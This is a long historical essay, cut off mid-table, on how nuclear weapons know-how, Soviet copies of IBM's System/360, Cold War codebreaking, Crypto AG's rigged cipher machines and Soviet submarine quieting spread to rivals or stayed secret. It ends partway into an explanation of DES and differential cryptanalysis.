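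The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said their craft takes years to learn. One said a newcomer needs five years to become useful, and another said full training takes ten. In the late 1980s, one thought there were about fifty good designers in the country. Another had tried to write down what he knew in a classified textbook and found he could not. Several called their work an art. They did not fully trust their computer programs, and one considered a prediction pretty good if the measured power of a test came within 25% of it.

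Every later nuclear weapons programme whose history is reasonably well known took longer than the Manhattan Project, including the two that set out to copy its bomb. China's weapon scientists worked without anyone who had built a bomb before. The Soviet Union promised them a prototype in 1957 but withdrew the promise in 1959, and they remembered the few Soviet weapon designers who came to China as "mute monks who would read but not speak". American officials said that China later gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb China had already tested, yet Pakistan needed several years to master it.

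There are good objections, most of which MacKenzie and Spinardi raise themselves. The designers they interviewed had a motive to stress judgement and experience, because they were then arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that neither the few weapon scientists who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied that such knowledge mattered. Another objection is that the interviewees had worked on advanced warheads with narrow margins, and a heavy, simple bomb may demand much less of its designer.

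The dates are weaker evidence than they look, because every country in the table had to make its own uranium or plutonium, and no one can tell how long the design alone would have taken if the material had been available. Iraq's case is also hard to interpret. It began in the 1970s, bought a great deal of equipment abroad and still had no bomb in 1991. Inspectors blamed a shortage of skilled people, but Israel had also bombed its reactor in 1981. The countries that came later also spent less than the United States or started with less industry, and some of what they lacked may have been ordinary written knowledge of metallurgy and engineering rather than tacit knowledge.

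The Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India all appear to have succeeded with their first tests, although North Korea's first test, in 2006, was far weaker than planned. These successes are the biggest problem for the argument that building a bomb requires hands-on experience from an earlier project. If it did, the Soviet, French and Chinese teams should have failed more often than the American laboratory at Livermore, which failed at first even with the files of Los Alamos. The record better fits a weaker claim, that every new team has to learn the craft again, which takes some years and a large staff, but a determined government can provide both. A country that lets the craft lapse also has to relearn it, as the United States found with a warhead material called Fogbank.

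### The hydrogen bomb

Tacit knowledge seems to matter less for the hydrogen bomb, as MacKenzie and Spinardi concede. The Soviet Union, Britain and China all moved from fission to fusion faster than the United States had. They already had laboratories, trained staff and a working atomic bomb, so they mainly lacked an idea, which spies could steal or a good physicist could have independently.

American scientists worked through the 1940s on a hydrogen bomb design that turned out to be unworkable. Early in 1951 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and the physicist Edward Teller proposed a two-stage design, and a test in November 1952 showed that it worked. The Soviet Union exploded what it called a hydrogen bomb in August 1953, a "scant nine months" later, according to a CIA history in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. That bomb worked on a simpler principle, which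 limited its power. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955, so the American lead in equivalent weapons was three years.

How Soviet scientists reached the two-stage idea is still in dispute, and Fuchs is one suspected source. He attended a conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in 1946, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), and that year he and the mathematician John von Neumann filed a secret patent on a way of starting fusion. Some historians see a forerunner of the later design in the patent. Fuchs passed hydrogen bomb information to Moscow from Britain in 1948. But he was in a British prison by the time Ulam and Teller had their idea, so he can only have passed on earlier thinking, much of which the Americans themselves abandoned.

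In 1990 Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued that Soviet scientists could instead have worked out the principle from the fallout of the 1952 test. Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers of the Soviet bomb, recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague had collected fresh snow to look for traces, but that a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. By his account, several people in the Soviet laboratory came to the idea at about the same time in 1954. Sakharov had a stake in the answer, although he had no need to include the story about the drain. The Soviet team had also learned from American tests in the Pacific that spring that enormous explosions were possible, so they knew there was a better design to find. Independent discovery, encouraged by that knowledge, seems the most likely explanation.

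The Chinese case is clearer, and it is the best evidence of how little a leak can matter. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang 2024) reconstructs it from Chinese memoirs, blogs and official histories. When Premier Zhou Enlai asked in November 1964 how long a hydrogen bomb would take, the minister responsible said three to five years, and Zhou replied that five was too many. The scientists first studied the Soviet design of 1953, which they had obtained by means that are still unknown. After about a year their leader concluded that it could not lead to a true hydrogen bomb, though the programme later returned to it because it had nothing better.

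They then searched the foreign press. A group got special permission to borrow every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945, but found only one sentence about the hydrogen bomb. It credited the bomb to a brilliant idea of Edward Teller's without explaining the idea. Magazine photographs of missiles were slightly more useful, because they convinced one physicist that a hydrogen bomb must be quite unlike the device his colleagues had been studying.

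China's breakthrough on the hydrogen bomb came in Shanghai in the autumn of 1965. More than fifty researchers worked there in shifts around the clock for almost a hundred days, on computers so unreliable that physicists checked the results by hand. A programmer typed in a wrong figure, which produced a false yield of three megatons, and the mistake helped the physicist Yu Min see what they had been missing. Calculations in early November supported his new scheme. China tested it at reduced power on 28 December 1966, two years and two months after its first atomic bomb. The full-scale test followed on 17 June 1967, earlier than planned because the scientists wanted to beat France.

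Chinese participants had good reason to stress that they did it alone, but Qian Sanqiang, a senior Chinese nuclear official, is said to have met Fuchs in East Germany in July 1959, after Fuchs's release from prison. Zhang allows that Fuchs may have influenced one of the early Chinese schemes. The Chinese tested that scheme on their computers and dropped it, so even if the story is true, Fuchs's information did not give them a working design.

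American secrecy about the hydrogen bomb lasted much longer than the lead it protected. By 1979 the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all had the bomb for more than ten years. That year the magazine *The Progressive* prepared an article in which a journalist guessed at how the bomb worked, and the Department of Energy went to court to stop it. A judge blocked publication for some months, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The lawsuit had drawn attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of the guesses.

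## Soviet copies of Western computers

In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy System/360, the family of large computers with which IBM dominated the Western market. Unlike Soviet bomb designers, who depended on spies for American reports, computer designers could buy much of what they needed in a bookshop, because Soviet publishers sold translations of IBM's manuals. The copies still reached customers seven or eight years after the originals, and in 1985 the CIA expected the gap in computing to widen.

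### Why Moscow chose IBM

IBM announced System/360 in 1964. The models came in many sizes, and a program written for one would run on any other with enough memory and speed, so a customer could move to a bigger computer without rewriting its software. The Soviet Union had no comparable line. Twenty-six institutes and design bureaus were developing computers and their parts, and more than thirty plants made them, without a common standard. Users had to write much of their own software, and they often could not share it even with others who had the same model, because two machines of the same model were rarely identical.

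In 1966 the Soviet state plan called for a family of compatible computers named Ryad ("row"), later officially called ES, for Unified System. Victor Przhijalkovskiy, who became its chief designer in 1977, tells its history in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. The job first went to a Moscow institute whose director, Sergei Lebedev, had designed the BESM-6, then the fastest Soviet computer, but the institute showed little interest. In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn recommended adopting IBM's architecture, the set of instructions and data formats that programs rely on. A Soviet machine with the same architecture should be able to run IBM's programs, even if its circuits were different.

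Software was the main reason to copy IBM's computers. Dorodnitsyn told officials in September 1969 that the Soviet stock of programs was about where the American stock had been in 1960. IBM and its customers had already written a large library of programs, including operating systems. According to the CIA's secret study *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), Soviet planners also hoped that a proven design would cut development costs and bring mass production sooner. They could fill any gaps with imported IBM equipment.

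Some Soviet specialists thought it degrading to copy IBM. Others doubted that it would work without IBM's full documentation, or wanted to improve on the American design. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, describes these arguments in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers*. He recalls that Lebedev objected that large and small computers did different kinds of work, so hardly anyone would need to move a program between them.

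The most serious challenge to copying IBM came in late summer 1969 from Bashir Rameev, the designer of the Ural computers, who was in charge of Ryad's software. He wanted to switch to a design that the British firm ICL and the German firm Siemens made under licence from the American firm RCA. It was similar to IBM's, and the Europeans were ready to help. A deputy minister, Mikhail Sulim, backed him. Their opponents answered that IBM had better software and that the work was too far along to change. In December the minister for the radio industry decided to stay with IBM's design, and Rameev and Sulim left the programme.

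Accounts of this quarrel differ. Malinovsky, in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, describes political intrigue and personal struggles around Ryad. Levin, replying to an earlier book by Malinovsky, says that the choice mattered little because the systems were so alike. He adds that the government explored licences from ICL and Siemens until the end of 1969 but did not find the foreign currency in time. Kuzminskiy (2023) says that Dorodnitsyn spoke against copying IBM late in 1969. That is surprising given his commission's recommendation, and he may have changed his mind.

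### From plan to production

Soviet planners wanted factories to be producing Ryad computers in 1970. In late 1968 they brought in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland, which were reluctant to join because they had computer plans of their own. By August 1973, when the CIA finished its study, the programme was at least three years late. Soviet plants had built several dozen machines, and customers had received only a few of them.

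The CIA had no published production target to go on. From officials' remarks and the number of specialists in training, it worked out that Moscow had hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975, but it expected only a few hundred. That forecast was about right. The production table that Przhijalkovskiy later compiled shows that Soviet and Bulgarian factories had made only 1,025 by the end of 1975. Over the next fifteen years they averaged a little over 1,000 a year, far below even the lower target.

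The machines were also expensive. The mid-sized ES-1030 cost about 900,000 roubles ($1.2 million at the official exchange rate), while IBM's nearest equivalent cost about $250,000. The larger ES-1050 cost 3.5 million roubles ($4.8 million), compared with $1.7 million for IBM's equivalent. The official rate overvalued the rouble, so it is fairer to compare Ryad with computers Soviet customers could already buy. The Minsk-32, an older Soviet design, cost 320,000 roubles. The CIA expected the ES-1020, which had about the same computing power, to cost nearly twice as much.

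The CIA attributed the high prices to the cost of building prototypes. It thought Soviet agents had probably obtained System/360 machines and documents, which would have shortened the time needed to build a prototype. Time magazine reported in the late 1970s that the KGB had apparently taken a System/360 out of West Germany. The United States had also legally allowed some of the machines to go to Eastern Europe. They were still so scarce in 1970 that the lead institute sent its programmers to East Germany to use one. The institute got its own, second-hand, only in 1971.

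Having the machine did little to shorten the road from prototype to mass production. The CIA calculated what 3,000 of the simplest useful model, the ES-1020, would require each year:

| Needed for 3,000 machines a year | Soviet capacity around 1972 |
|---|---|
| 50–60 million integrated circuits | 30–40 million, shared with weapons makers and others |
| 10,000 magnetic disk units | almost none |
| 2 million square feet to assemble the processors | 500,000 at Minsk, the largest plant |

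An engineer who takes an IBM computer apart learns which circuits and disks it uses, but not how to make 50 million of the circuits and 10,000 of the disks. The Minsk plant was supposed to switch to Ryad computers, but it kept making the Minsk-32 and planned to triple its output.

### What the copies lacked

The Soviets first had trouble with the integrated circuits, or chips, which pack many electronic components onto a piece of silicon. For the Ryad computers they copied the 7400 series from the American firm Texas Instruments. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) compares the circuit diagrams, which were identical at first. Soviet factories then had production problems and added a transistor to reach a similar speed, whereas American firms got the speed by adding gold to selected parts of the chip, a delicate manufacturing step.

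The Polish ES-1032 computer had the same architecture as the Soviet models, but its processor, memory and input channels fitted into one cabinet instead of three, partly because its designers used genuine Texas Instruments chips. Przhijalkovskiy says that the Soviet equivalents performed half as well. The Poles also had better circuit boards and newer memory. The Soviet Union did not import the machine. Its military authorities banned foreign components that had no Soviet equivalent, presumably because the West could cut off the supply.

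Published knowledge sometimes misled the Soviet designers. Western journals had praised circuit boards with many layers, and the ES-1050 used boards with twelve. American designers had become less keen on them because more layers meant more faulty boards, and they typically used no more than four for a similar number of parts. Engineers who had built such boards knew about the failures, but readers in Moscow mostly saw the praise. The ES-1050's fast circuits also ran very hot, and some of the machines barely worked for long periods after installation.

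Copying the software also took longer than expected. IBM's microcode, the lowest layer of instructions, was nearly useless to the copiers because it depended on the timing of IBM's circuits. Western experts judged that duplicating the operating systems took the Soviet bloc about as long as writing them had taken IBM. Young programmers found the work dull. The commands stayed in English, and some operators kept a dictionary beside them.

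Copying IBM's computers eventually let the Soviet bloc use IBM's software. The East German ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, and by the mid-1980s the bloc was using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978. Application programs, such as airline booking systems, were much easier to obtain and copy.

### The gap in 1985

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology*, a secret assessment from March 1985, estimated the American lead in each area of computing by comparing when each side first delivered equivalent civilian products.

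| Technology | Estimated American lead |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| Small 16-bit computers | 4–6 years |
| Large general-purpose computers (Ryad) | 7–8 years |
| Large software systems | 5–10 years |
| High-performance magnetic storage | about 10 years or more |

The dates don't account for quantity or quality, which the analysts thought would add several years to the lag, about four in Ryad's case. They also assumed that civilian products were a fair guide to what the Soviet military had, so they could have missed a secret military computer.

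The best-known Soviet chip copy was the K580, modelled on Intel's 8080A, an early microprocessor (a whole processor on one chip). It appeared five years after the original, and the CIA's other examples of copied chips followed their originals by three to seven years. Soviet designers adapted the American layouts to suit their own factories. The CIA analysts thought that a Soviet team would need one to four years to reverse engineer a Western microprocessor, while even a novice could copy a program at once.

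Making the chip in quantity was even harder. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected, on fragmentary evidence, that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Manufacturers that make chips in large numbers can quickly find which steps are ruining them. American firms credited much of their progress to this, so higher sales also helped them make better chips. Soviet factories made too few chips to learn as fast.

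Disk drives need precision bearings, good metal plates and magnetic coatings, and Soviet industry was short of all three, according to Przhijalkovskiy. The Soviet Union announced its own 200-megabyte drive about ten years after IBM's and four years after Bulgaria began making a comparable one.

The Soviet Union could sometimes buy the manufacturing process as well. In the mid-1970s it ordered a complete factory from a Japanese firm to make plated-wire memory, which stores data in a thin magnetic film on wires. Such memory keeps its contents when the power fails and resists radiation, and the United States had used it in the guidance computers of its Polaris and Poseidon missiles. The sellers supplied enough documentation for Soviet engineers to build duplicate factories. The sellers handed over the plant in Yerevan, Soviet Armenia, in December 1976, the year they stopped making plated-wire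 memory themselves.

The plant's rated capacity was 120 million bits a year, more than the plants in Japan could make. In its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million bits, less than 5% of capacity, which is very low even for a new factory. The CIA attributed this to the poor quality of Soviet base metals, not the Japanese equipment. Soviet copies of Rolls-Royce's turbine blades had suffered from a similar weakness thirty years earlier.

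### CoCom and the covert buyers

The United States and its allies had tried since 1949 to keep such equipment out of Soviet hands through CoCom, the committee that limited exports of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Its members, which came to include Japan and nearly all of NATO, agreed on lists of restricted goods, and each government enforced the lists through its own export licences. No treaty bound the members, and the committee could not punish a government that failed to enforce the lists.

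CoCom stopped some large sales. By 1973 the Soviet Union had failed to buy a complete plant for making integrated circuits, and Washington had refused an American firm's application to export two plants for magnetic tape and disk packs, worth nearly $50 million. The Carter administration blocked the sale of the Cyber 76, a $13 million computer that Moscow said it wanted for weather forecasting. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency, which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, used a related model.

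Much Western equipment still reached the Soviet Union despite export controls. The CIA found that Soviet laboratories and plants were making integrated circuits with American, British, Japanese and French equipment. Some purchases were legal, while others went through intermediaries or companies that broke the rules, as the Japanese firm Toshiba later did by selling machine tools for submarine propellers.

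Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who evaluated the science and technology that Soviet agents collected, showed the West how organised the covert buying was. In 1981 he began passing documents to French intelligence, which gave him the code name Farewell, and President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him that July. The some 4,000 documents Vetrov handed over showed that Soviet ministries drew up lists of the Western technology they wanted and that intelligence officers abroad worked through them. In 1983 France expelled 47 Soviet officials.

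Gus Weiss, an American official, later wrote that the United States used the lists to supply the Soviet Union with faulty chips and designs. Little independent evidence confirms this, and historians dispute the most dramatic version, in which sabotaged software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline. The disclosures do show that the collecting was systematic. The CIA's later estimates, from 1985, still put the Soviet Union years behind in every part of computing, so theft on that scale had not closed the gap, though it may have kept it from being larger.

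### Secrecy or the embargo?

Secrecy about the design explains very little of Ryad's lag. IBM's engineers described the System/360 architecture in the company's journal in April 1964. *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (1978) lists that article among its references. A Soviet publisher released a book on IBM's operating principles in 1969. The CIA concluded in 1980 that IBM's documents, both open and proprietary, had helped the Ryad designers more than studying IBM's machines had.

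The Soviets needed almost no time to learn the principle, so the lag was the time they took to decide and build. Dorodnitsyn's commission recommended the copy nearly three years after IBM's article, and the first machines reached customers about five years after that, in early 1972. IBM did keep some things secret, including manufacturing methods and part of its software. By 1980 it was moving more of its operating systems into proprietary microcode, and the CIA expected Soviet spies to target the company itself as a result.

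The embargo's contribution is harder to judge because Soviet computer makers also suffered from poor materials, weak quality control and rivalry between ministries, which no export licence could have solved. The CIA also blamed the secrecy that kept Soviet institutes from knowing about each other's work. Experience at Yerevan suggests that a complete chip plant might have disappointed its buyers too.

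A factory built in Minsk with a French company for $55 million made a million eight-layer circuit boards a year and supplied the whole Ryad programme. In 1985 the CIA thought more such purchases could narrow particular gaps, at least for a while. Denying the Soviet Union complete chip plants therefore probably lengthened the American lead more than secrecy about computer designs did, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

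### Did copying destroy a capable industry?

Critics of Ryad say that it ruined a Soviet computer industry that could design good machines of its own. The BESM-6 supports them. It appeared in the late 1960s and could do a million operations a second, and Kuzminskiy points out that the early Ryad machines were slower. Ryad also took over people and institutes. *Computing in the Soviet Space Program* records that in December 1968 the ministry transferred an entire Moscow computer institute, with nearly 1,700 employees and its research programme, to the new Ryad centre. A country that copies a finished product also starts behind. By 1973, when the CIA predicted that Ryad would keep Soviet computers inferior to Western ones, IBM had already moved on to its next series.

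The production record suggests that copying did not end the Soviet Union's own designs. Soviet factories kept building the Soviet-designed BESM-6 until 1983, making 454 in all. Lebedev's institute stayed outside Ryad and developed its own high-performance line, the Elbrus. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had built five to ten Elbrus computers a year since 1979, and a Soviet scientist said in September 1983 that nobody had yet produced the more powerful Elbrus-2. The Elbrus still used some foreign ideas, since its basic organisation resembled that of a machine the American firm Burroughs had first delivered in 1970.

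A lack of advanced chips held back the Ryad family of IBM copies in the 1980s, and its designers had to abandon most of a planned set of models. An independent Soviet design would have needed the same chips, as well as software, which was the country's weakest point in 1969. Soviet and Bulgarian plants eventually built 16,919 Ryad machines, and in 1979 the family made up about 72% of all Soviet computers. Przhijalkovskiy and Levin had careers to defend when they praised the programme, but the CIA had no such interest, and it called the idea of copying IBM sound in the same study that described Ryad as in serious trouble.

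Copying a Western computer family was probably Moscow's best choice for ordinary data processing. Rameev's proposal is the more interesting alternative, because ICL and Siemens were offering help from engineers who had built the machines, and Ryad's designers most lacked that kind of experience. Nobody can know whether the British and German governments would have allowed enough of that help to make a difference.

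## Codebreaking and submarine tracking, advantages that end when the rival learns of them

When Soviet engineers copied IBM's computers, IBM's own machines still worked as well as before. An advantage in codebreaking is more fragile because it depends on a flaw in the rival's cipher. Once the rival learns of the codebreaking, it can change the cipher without matching the codebreakers' skill, so the advantage lasts only as long as that change takes.

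### The ciphers that went dark in 1948

After the Second World War, the US Army's codebreakers read messages of the Soviet armed forces, police and industry. *The SIGINT Background* (Hatch and Benson, 2000), a short official history from the National Security Agency (NSA), compares the results with the wartime successes against Germany and Japan. Over several months in 1948, the Americans lost access to all the Soviet cipher systems they had been reading. The codebreakers called these losses "Black Friday".

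Popular accounts describe a more sudden change. PuzzCulture's *Puzzle History*, which draws on Stephen Budiansky's book *Code Warriors*, says that on 1 November 1948 dummy messages replaced all traffic on Soviet military, naval and police radio links, and that real messages returned the next spring with much better encryption.

The most likely source of the leak is William Weisband, a Russian linguist at Arlington Hall, the codebreakers' headquarters in Virginia. The KGB had recruited him in 1934. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1995) describes him as wandering around, picking up gossip from colleagues, and getting himself onto distribution lists for documents that did not concern his section. The FBI was shocked to learn in 1950 where he worked. He denied everything and was never charged with spying, but he spent a year in prison for contempt of a grand jury.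 He died in 1967 without admitting anything.

NSA historians differ on how sure they are that William Weisband told Moscow about American work on Soviet ciphers. Hatch and Benson state it as fact, while NSA's *The Days of BOURBON* says "probably". Johnson thinks he almost certainly gave the Soviets critical information, but adds that the FBI never found out what, if anything, he passed. Better evidence may come from the Soviet side. Spartacus Educational's *William Weisband* quotes an internal Soviet memorandum of February 1948 that credits him with a year of valuable documents on the subject, though the website is not always careful. If the memorandum is genuine, his reports began in early 1947 and Moscow took between one and two years to change its ciphers.

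CrimeReads suggests that Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for Moscow, may also have given the warning. But Philby took up his post in Washington only in 1949, and Johnson says that Philby and his fellow spies did not know the technical details.

After the loss, the Americans turned to Soviet teleprinter messages that had not been enciphered, and searched college campuses for enough linguists to read them. American leaders still had little access to Soviet messages when the Korean War began in June 1950. It is not clear that reading the lost ciphers would have helped. In 1952 analysts went back through the unprocessed intercepts from June 1950 and found no message that would have warned of the invasion, but they could not check the Soviet messages they were unable to decipher. In 1957 a government panel was still pessimistic about the long-term chances of breaking the best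 Soviet ciphers.

### Messages already sent

One codebreaking project survived the leaks. Venona was the American effort to read cables that Soviet intelligence officers had exchanged with Moscow, mostly during the war. A Soviet clerk first turned the words into numbers with a codebook and then added random digits, the key, from a printed pad. The result is unbreakable if nobody uses the same page of key twice. But during the German invasion of 1941 the KGB's pad factory printed some pages in duplicate and sent the copies to offices that did not know about each other. If two messages used the same page, a codebreaker could subtract one from the other:

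(code 1 + key) − (code 2 + key) = code 1 − code 2

The key cancels out, leaving a mixture of the two coded texts. The codebreaker can then guess a phrase in one message and check whether that guess produces sensible text in the other.

Richard Hallock, an army lieutenant, found the first sign of reused pages in October 1943, after his section compared the beginnings and endings of some 5,000 messages on punched cards. In December 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner read part of a 1944 cable that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. He broke into the text through the codes for "spell" and "end spell", which KGB clerks put around foreign words. A Soviet defector and a half-burned codebook that the Finns had seized from a Soviet consulate also helped. Each translation still took about a year of one person's work.

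Moscow probably knew about Venona from Weisband, and certainly from Philby, the British liaison officer to the project. But the Americans already had the cables, and no new cipher could protect them. Work on them continued until 1980, when they were about 35 years old. Moscow could still protect some of the people mentioned in them. In 1951 Philby warned Donald Maclean, a British diplomat whom the FBI was about to identify, and Maclean fled to Moscow. But Venona exposed Klaus Fuchs and, through a chain of other agents, led the FBI to Weisband.

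### Crypto AG

The CIA and West German intelligence (the BND) sold other countries cipher machines with built-in flaws that let the two agencies easily read what customers sent. The machines came from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that supplied some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to Daily Sabah (2020). The company had been close to American codebreakers for years through what the National Security Archive describes as a handshake deal between its founder, Boris Hagelin, and the codebreaker William Friedman. DW reports that the CIA and the BND signed a secret agreement in Munich in 1970 and ran the company together from then on.

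The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto, but several friendly countries did. The governments under surveillance were paying for it through their purchases, and Crypto's annual sales grew from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, according to a table from a CIA history in The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century — V*, a reprint from the *Washington Post*.

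A customer could not easily find the flaw by using the machine, since a rigged machine still scrambled and unscrambled messages. Finding it took a good cryptographer with a reason to look, such as Peter Frutiger, an engineer at Crypto. He had long suspected that the company was working with German intelligence, and on trips to Damascus he fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission. The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6* reports that in 1977 the NSA complained that it could suddenly no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages, and Crypto's chief executive fired Frutiger. The CIA was furious, because it would rather have kept him quiet on the payroll.

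The secret survived that episode and later, more public ones. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. In 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that the NSA had rigged the company's machines. Crypto stayed in business, and years of rumour did less immediate damage to the operation than one engineer who had known exactly what to change. Governments that suspected their machines may have lacked the experts to prove the rigging, or may have had nothing they trusted more.

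The full story of Crypto AG came out in February 2020, when Miller (2020) published *The intelligence coup of the century* with German and Swiss broadcasters, after a 96-page CIA history reached reporters. In *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020), the security expert Bruce Schneier remarked that people had long known about the rigging and that only the documents were new. The BND had sold its share in the early 1990s and the CIA had sold the business in 2018, so the operation had ended before the leak.

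### Listening for submarines

The American advantage against Soviet submarines also rested on a flaw in the rival's equipment, since the submarines were noisy. A submarine's gears, generators and propeller give off steady low notes that can carry for hundreds of miles in deep water. From the 1950s the US Navy listened for them with SOSUS, a network of underwater microphones on the seabed. Owen Cote's *The Third Battle*, a history of American anti-submarine warfare, explains that SOSUS gave a rough area, and a patrol aircraft then flew there and dropped floating microphones to narrow down the position until it could release a homing torpedo.

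The Americans had made their own submarines quieter. In the *Thresher* class of the early 1960s, they mounted the engines on a flexible raft so that less vibration reached the hull. They expected the Soviet Union to do the same, and were surprised for almost twenty years that it did not. It was no secret that a quiet submarine is harder to find, but the Soviet navy may not have known how far away the Americans could hear its submarines.

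John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1967 and offered his services, according to The National Interest's *Victor III*. He retired from the navy in 1976 but kept spying through people he had recruited, including family members, until his arrest in 1985. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the ring had access to cipher machines and their keys, messages to and from missile submarines, and reports on how well American submarines tracked Soviet ones. Admiral James Watkins, the head of the navy, said the greatest potential damage was to anti-submarine warfare. According to a 2005 magazine article reproduced by the Submarine Force Museum, Walker could also describe SOSUS, and the Soviets used his material and other intelligence to rewrite their naval war plans.

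The stolen keys gave Moscow the same kind of advantage. It could presumably read secret American naval messages for years, but it lost that access when the Americans found out.

### Why the Soviet boats became quiet

Americans have blamed the quieter Soviet submarines on Walker and on two companies that broke the CoCom export rules. A Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines for shaping propellers, and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied the controls.

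| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 1960s | The US Navy's quiet *Thresher* class enters service |
| 1967 | Walker begins spying |
| 1976 | American specialists find new Delta-class missile submarines still loud |
| 1978 | The first Victor III, a much quieter attack submarine, enters service |
| 1982–83 | Toshiba's machines reach a Leningrad shipyard |
| Mid-1980s | The Akula class enters service, about as quiet as many American boats |

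Toshiba's machines arrived at least four years too late to explain why the Victor III was quiet. Cote thinks its designers probably put the machinery on rafts, as the Americans had done some seventeen years earlier, which required no special propeller. Watkins told Congress in 1984 that the US Navy could still find the Victor III by listening for very low tones, including those from its propeller blades. Better propellers reduce the blade noise, so the machines could have helped with the Akula, which combined the Victor III's quiet machinery with a quieter propeller.

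Walker's information came early enough to have influenced the Victor III, since eleven years is enough time to design and build a new class of submarine. The National Interest's *The Soviet Navy Had Help in Building This Submarine* repeats a claim that some naval people called the Victor IIIs "Walker submarines", but the nickname is only evidence of what people believed. The Deltas of 1976 count somewhat against Walker's influence, because they were loud after nine years of his reports, when American specialists had predicted quiet boats. They may have been too far along to change, however.

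Without Soviet design records, nobody can say when the quieting work began or who ordered it. Walker probably convinced Soviet admirals that noise was a more urgent problem than they had thought, and Soviet engineers then did most of the work, using methods the Americans had already shown to be practical. A review by the Naval Submarine League reasonably lists both Walker and the Toshiba sale among the major blows to the American effort in Cote's account, though the two did their damage at different times.

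The Soviet Union also avoided the listening network without making its boats quieter. From 1973 its Delta-class submarines carried missiles with a range of several thousand miles, so they could threaten the United States from waters near home without passing the American barriers.

After Walker told the Soviets that their submarines were too noisy, they took eleven years to field a quiet attack submarine and longer to field one that could escape SOSUS. Changing their ciphers in 1948 had required new pads and procedures, but quieting the fleet meant designing and building new submarines while many of the old ones stayed in service. By the time the Akula appeared, the American advantage had lasted most of two decades after the leak.

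### When to conceal and when to reveal

Mahnken pointed out that a rival does not take account of a weapon it has never heard of. Brendan Green and Austin Long illustrated the problem in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet doomsday machine deters no one because Moscow has not yet announced it. But most earlier scholars concluded that governments have little reason to reveal such capabilities, since the rival may then fix the weakness they exploit.

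Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that in a long peacetime rivalry, a government may gain more from impressing its rival than it loses by giving up some secrecy. They argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it has a substitute and doubts that the rival can find an effective countermeasure. A broken cipher usually meets neither condition, because the state has no substitute for it and the rival can change ciphers.

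Submarine tracking was a better candidate for disclosure than codebreaking, because the US Navy had several ways to find Soviet submarines and the Soviets could not quickly replace their whole fleet. In 1986 Watkins publicly described a plan to send American submarines into Soviet home waters in wartime to hunt missile submarines. One aim was to make the Soviet navy keep its best boats at home to guard them. The US Navy had most of this strategy in place by the late 1970s, but Walker's arrest in 1985 had probably made it less risky to discuss, since the Soviets already knew much of what there was to hide.

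Even when a rival cannot counter a capability, revealing it may help the technology spread, a risk that Allison and Herzog (2020) raised in *Correspondence*, an exchange with Green and Long. A government that reveals a weapon to impress one rival may also show several other countries that it is worth building. The theory is also hard to test, because scholars can study only the capabilities that have come to light. If Crypto AG's owners had destroyed their files, historians would have had little more than rumours to go on.

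## The NSA's mathematical lead and its rediscovery in public

The flaws in Crypto AG's machines helped the CIA only against governments that bought the machines. The NSA also had a broader advantage, because its mathematicians knew unpublished general methods of attacking and designing ciphers. A rival that got such a method, from a leak or by doing the mathematics itself, had almost nothing left to build.

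The Data Encryption Standard (DES) provides the best record of how long one of these methods stayed secret. The US government adopted this cipher in 1977 for unclassified data, and banks came to use it around the world. IBM's designers built it to resist an attack that the public did not learn of until about 1990.

### How DES scrambles a message

DES is a block cipher, which encrypts a message in pieces of fixed size, here 64 bits (ones and zeros). Sender and receiver share a secret 56-bit key. The basic operation is XOR, written ⊕, which gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. XORing a message with a key hides it, and XORing the result with the same key recovers the message.

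DES splits each block into two halves and processes them in 16 rounds. Each round XORs bits of one half with bits of the key and sends the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. It then shuffles the output and XORs it into the other half, and the halves swap roles for the next round. Everything in DES except the S-boxes is linear, so without them an attacker could find the key by solving simple equations. An attacker can also try every key, but there are about 72 quadrillion.

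### Differential cryptanalysis

Differential cryptanalysis is a way of finding the key by comparing pairs of encrypted messages. The attacker picks two messages, m and m′, that differ in known places, and gets a machine that holds the secret key k to encrypt both. The key cancels out of the difference, much as it did in the Soviet cables that shared a page of key:

(m ⊕ k) ⊕ (m′ ⊕ k) = m ⊕ m′

So the attacker knows how the two inputs to an S-box differ without knowing either input. The S-box's output then gives the attacker some information. Suppose a toy cipher takes a three-bit message, XORs it with a secret key, looks the result up in the S-box below, and XORs the output with a second secret key.

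| Two inputs that differ only in the last bit | Their outputs | Difference between the outputs |
|---|---|---|
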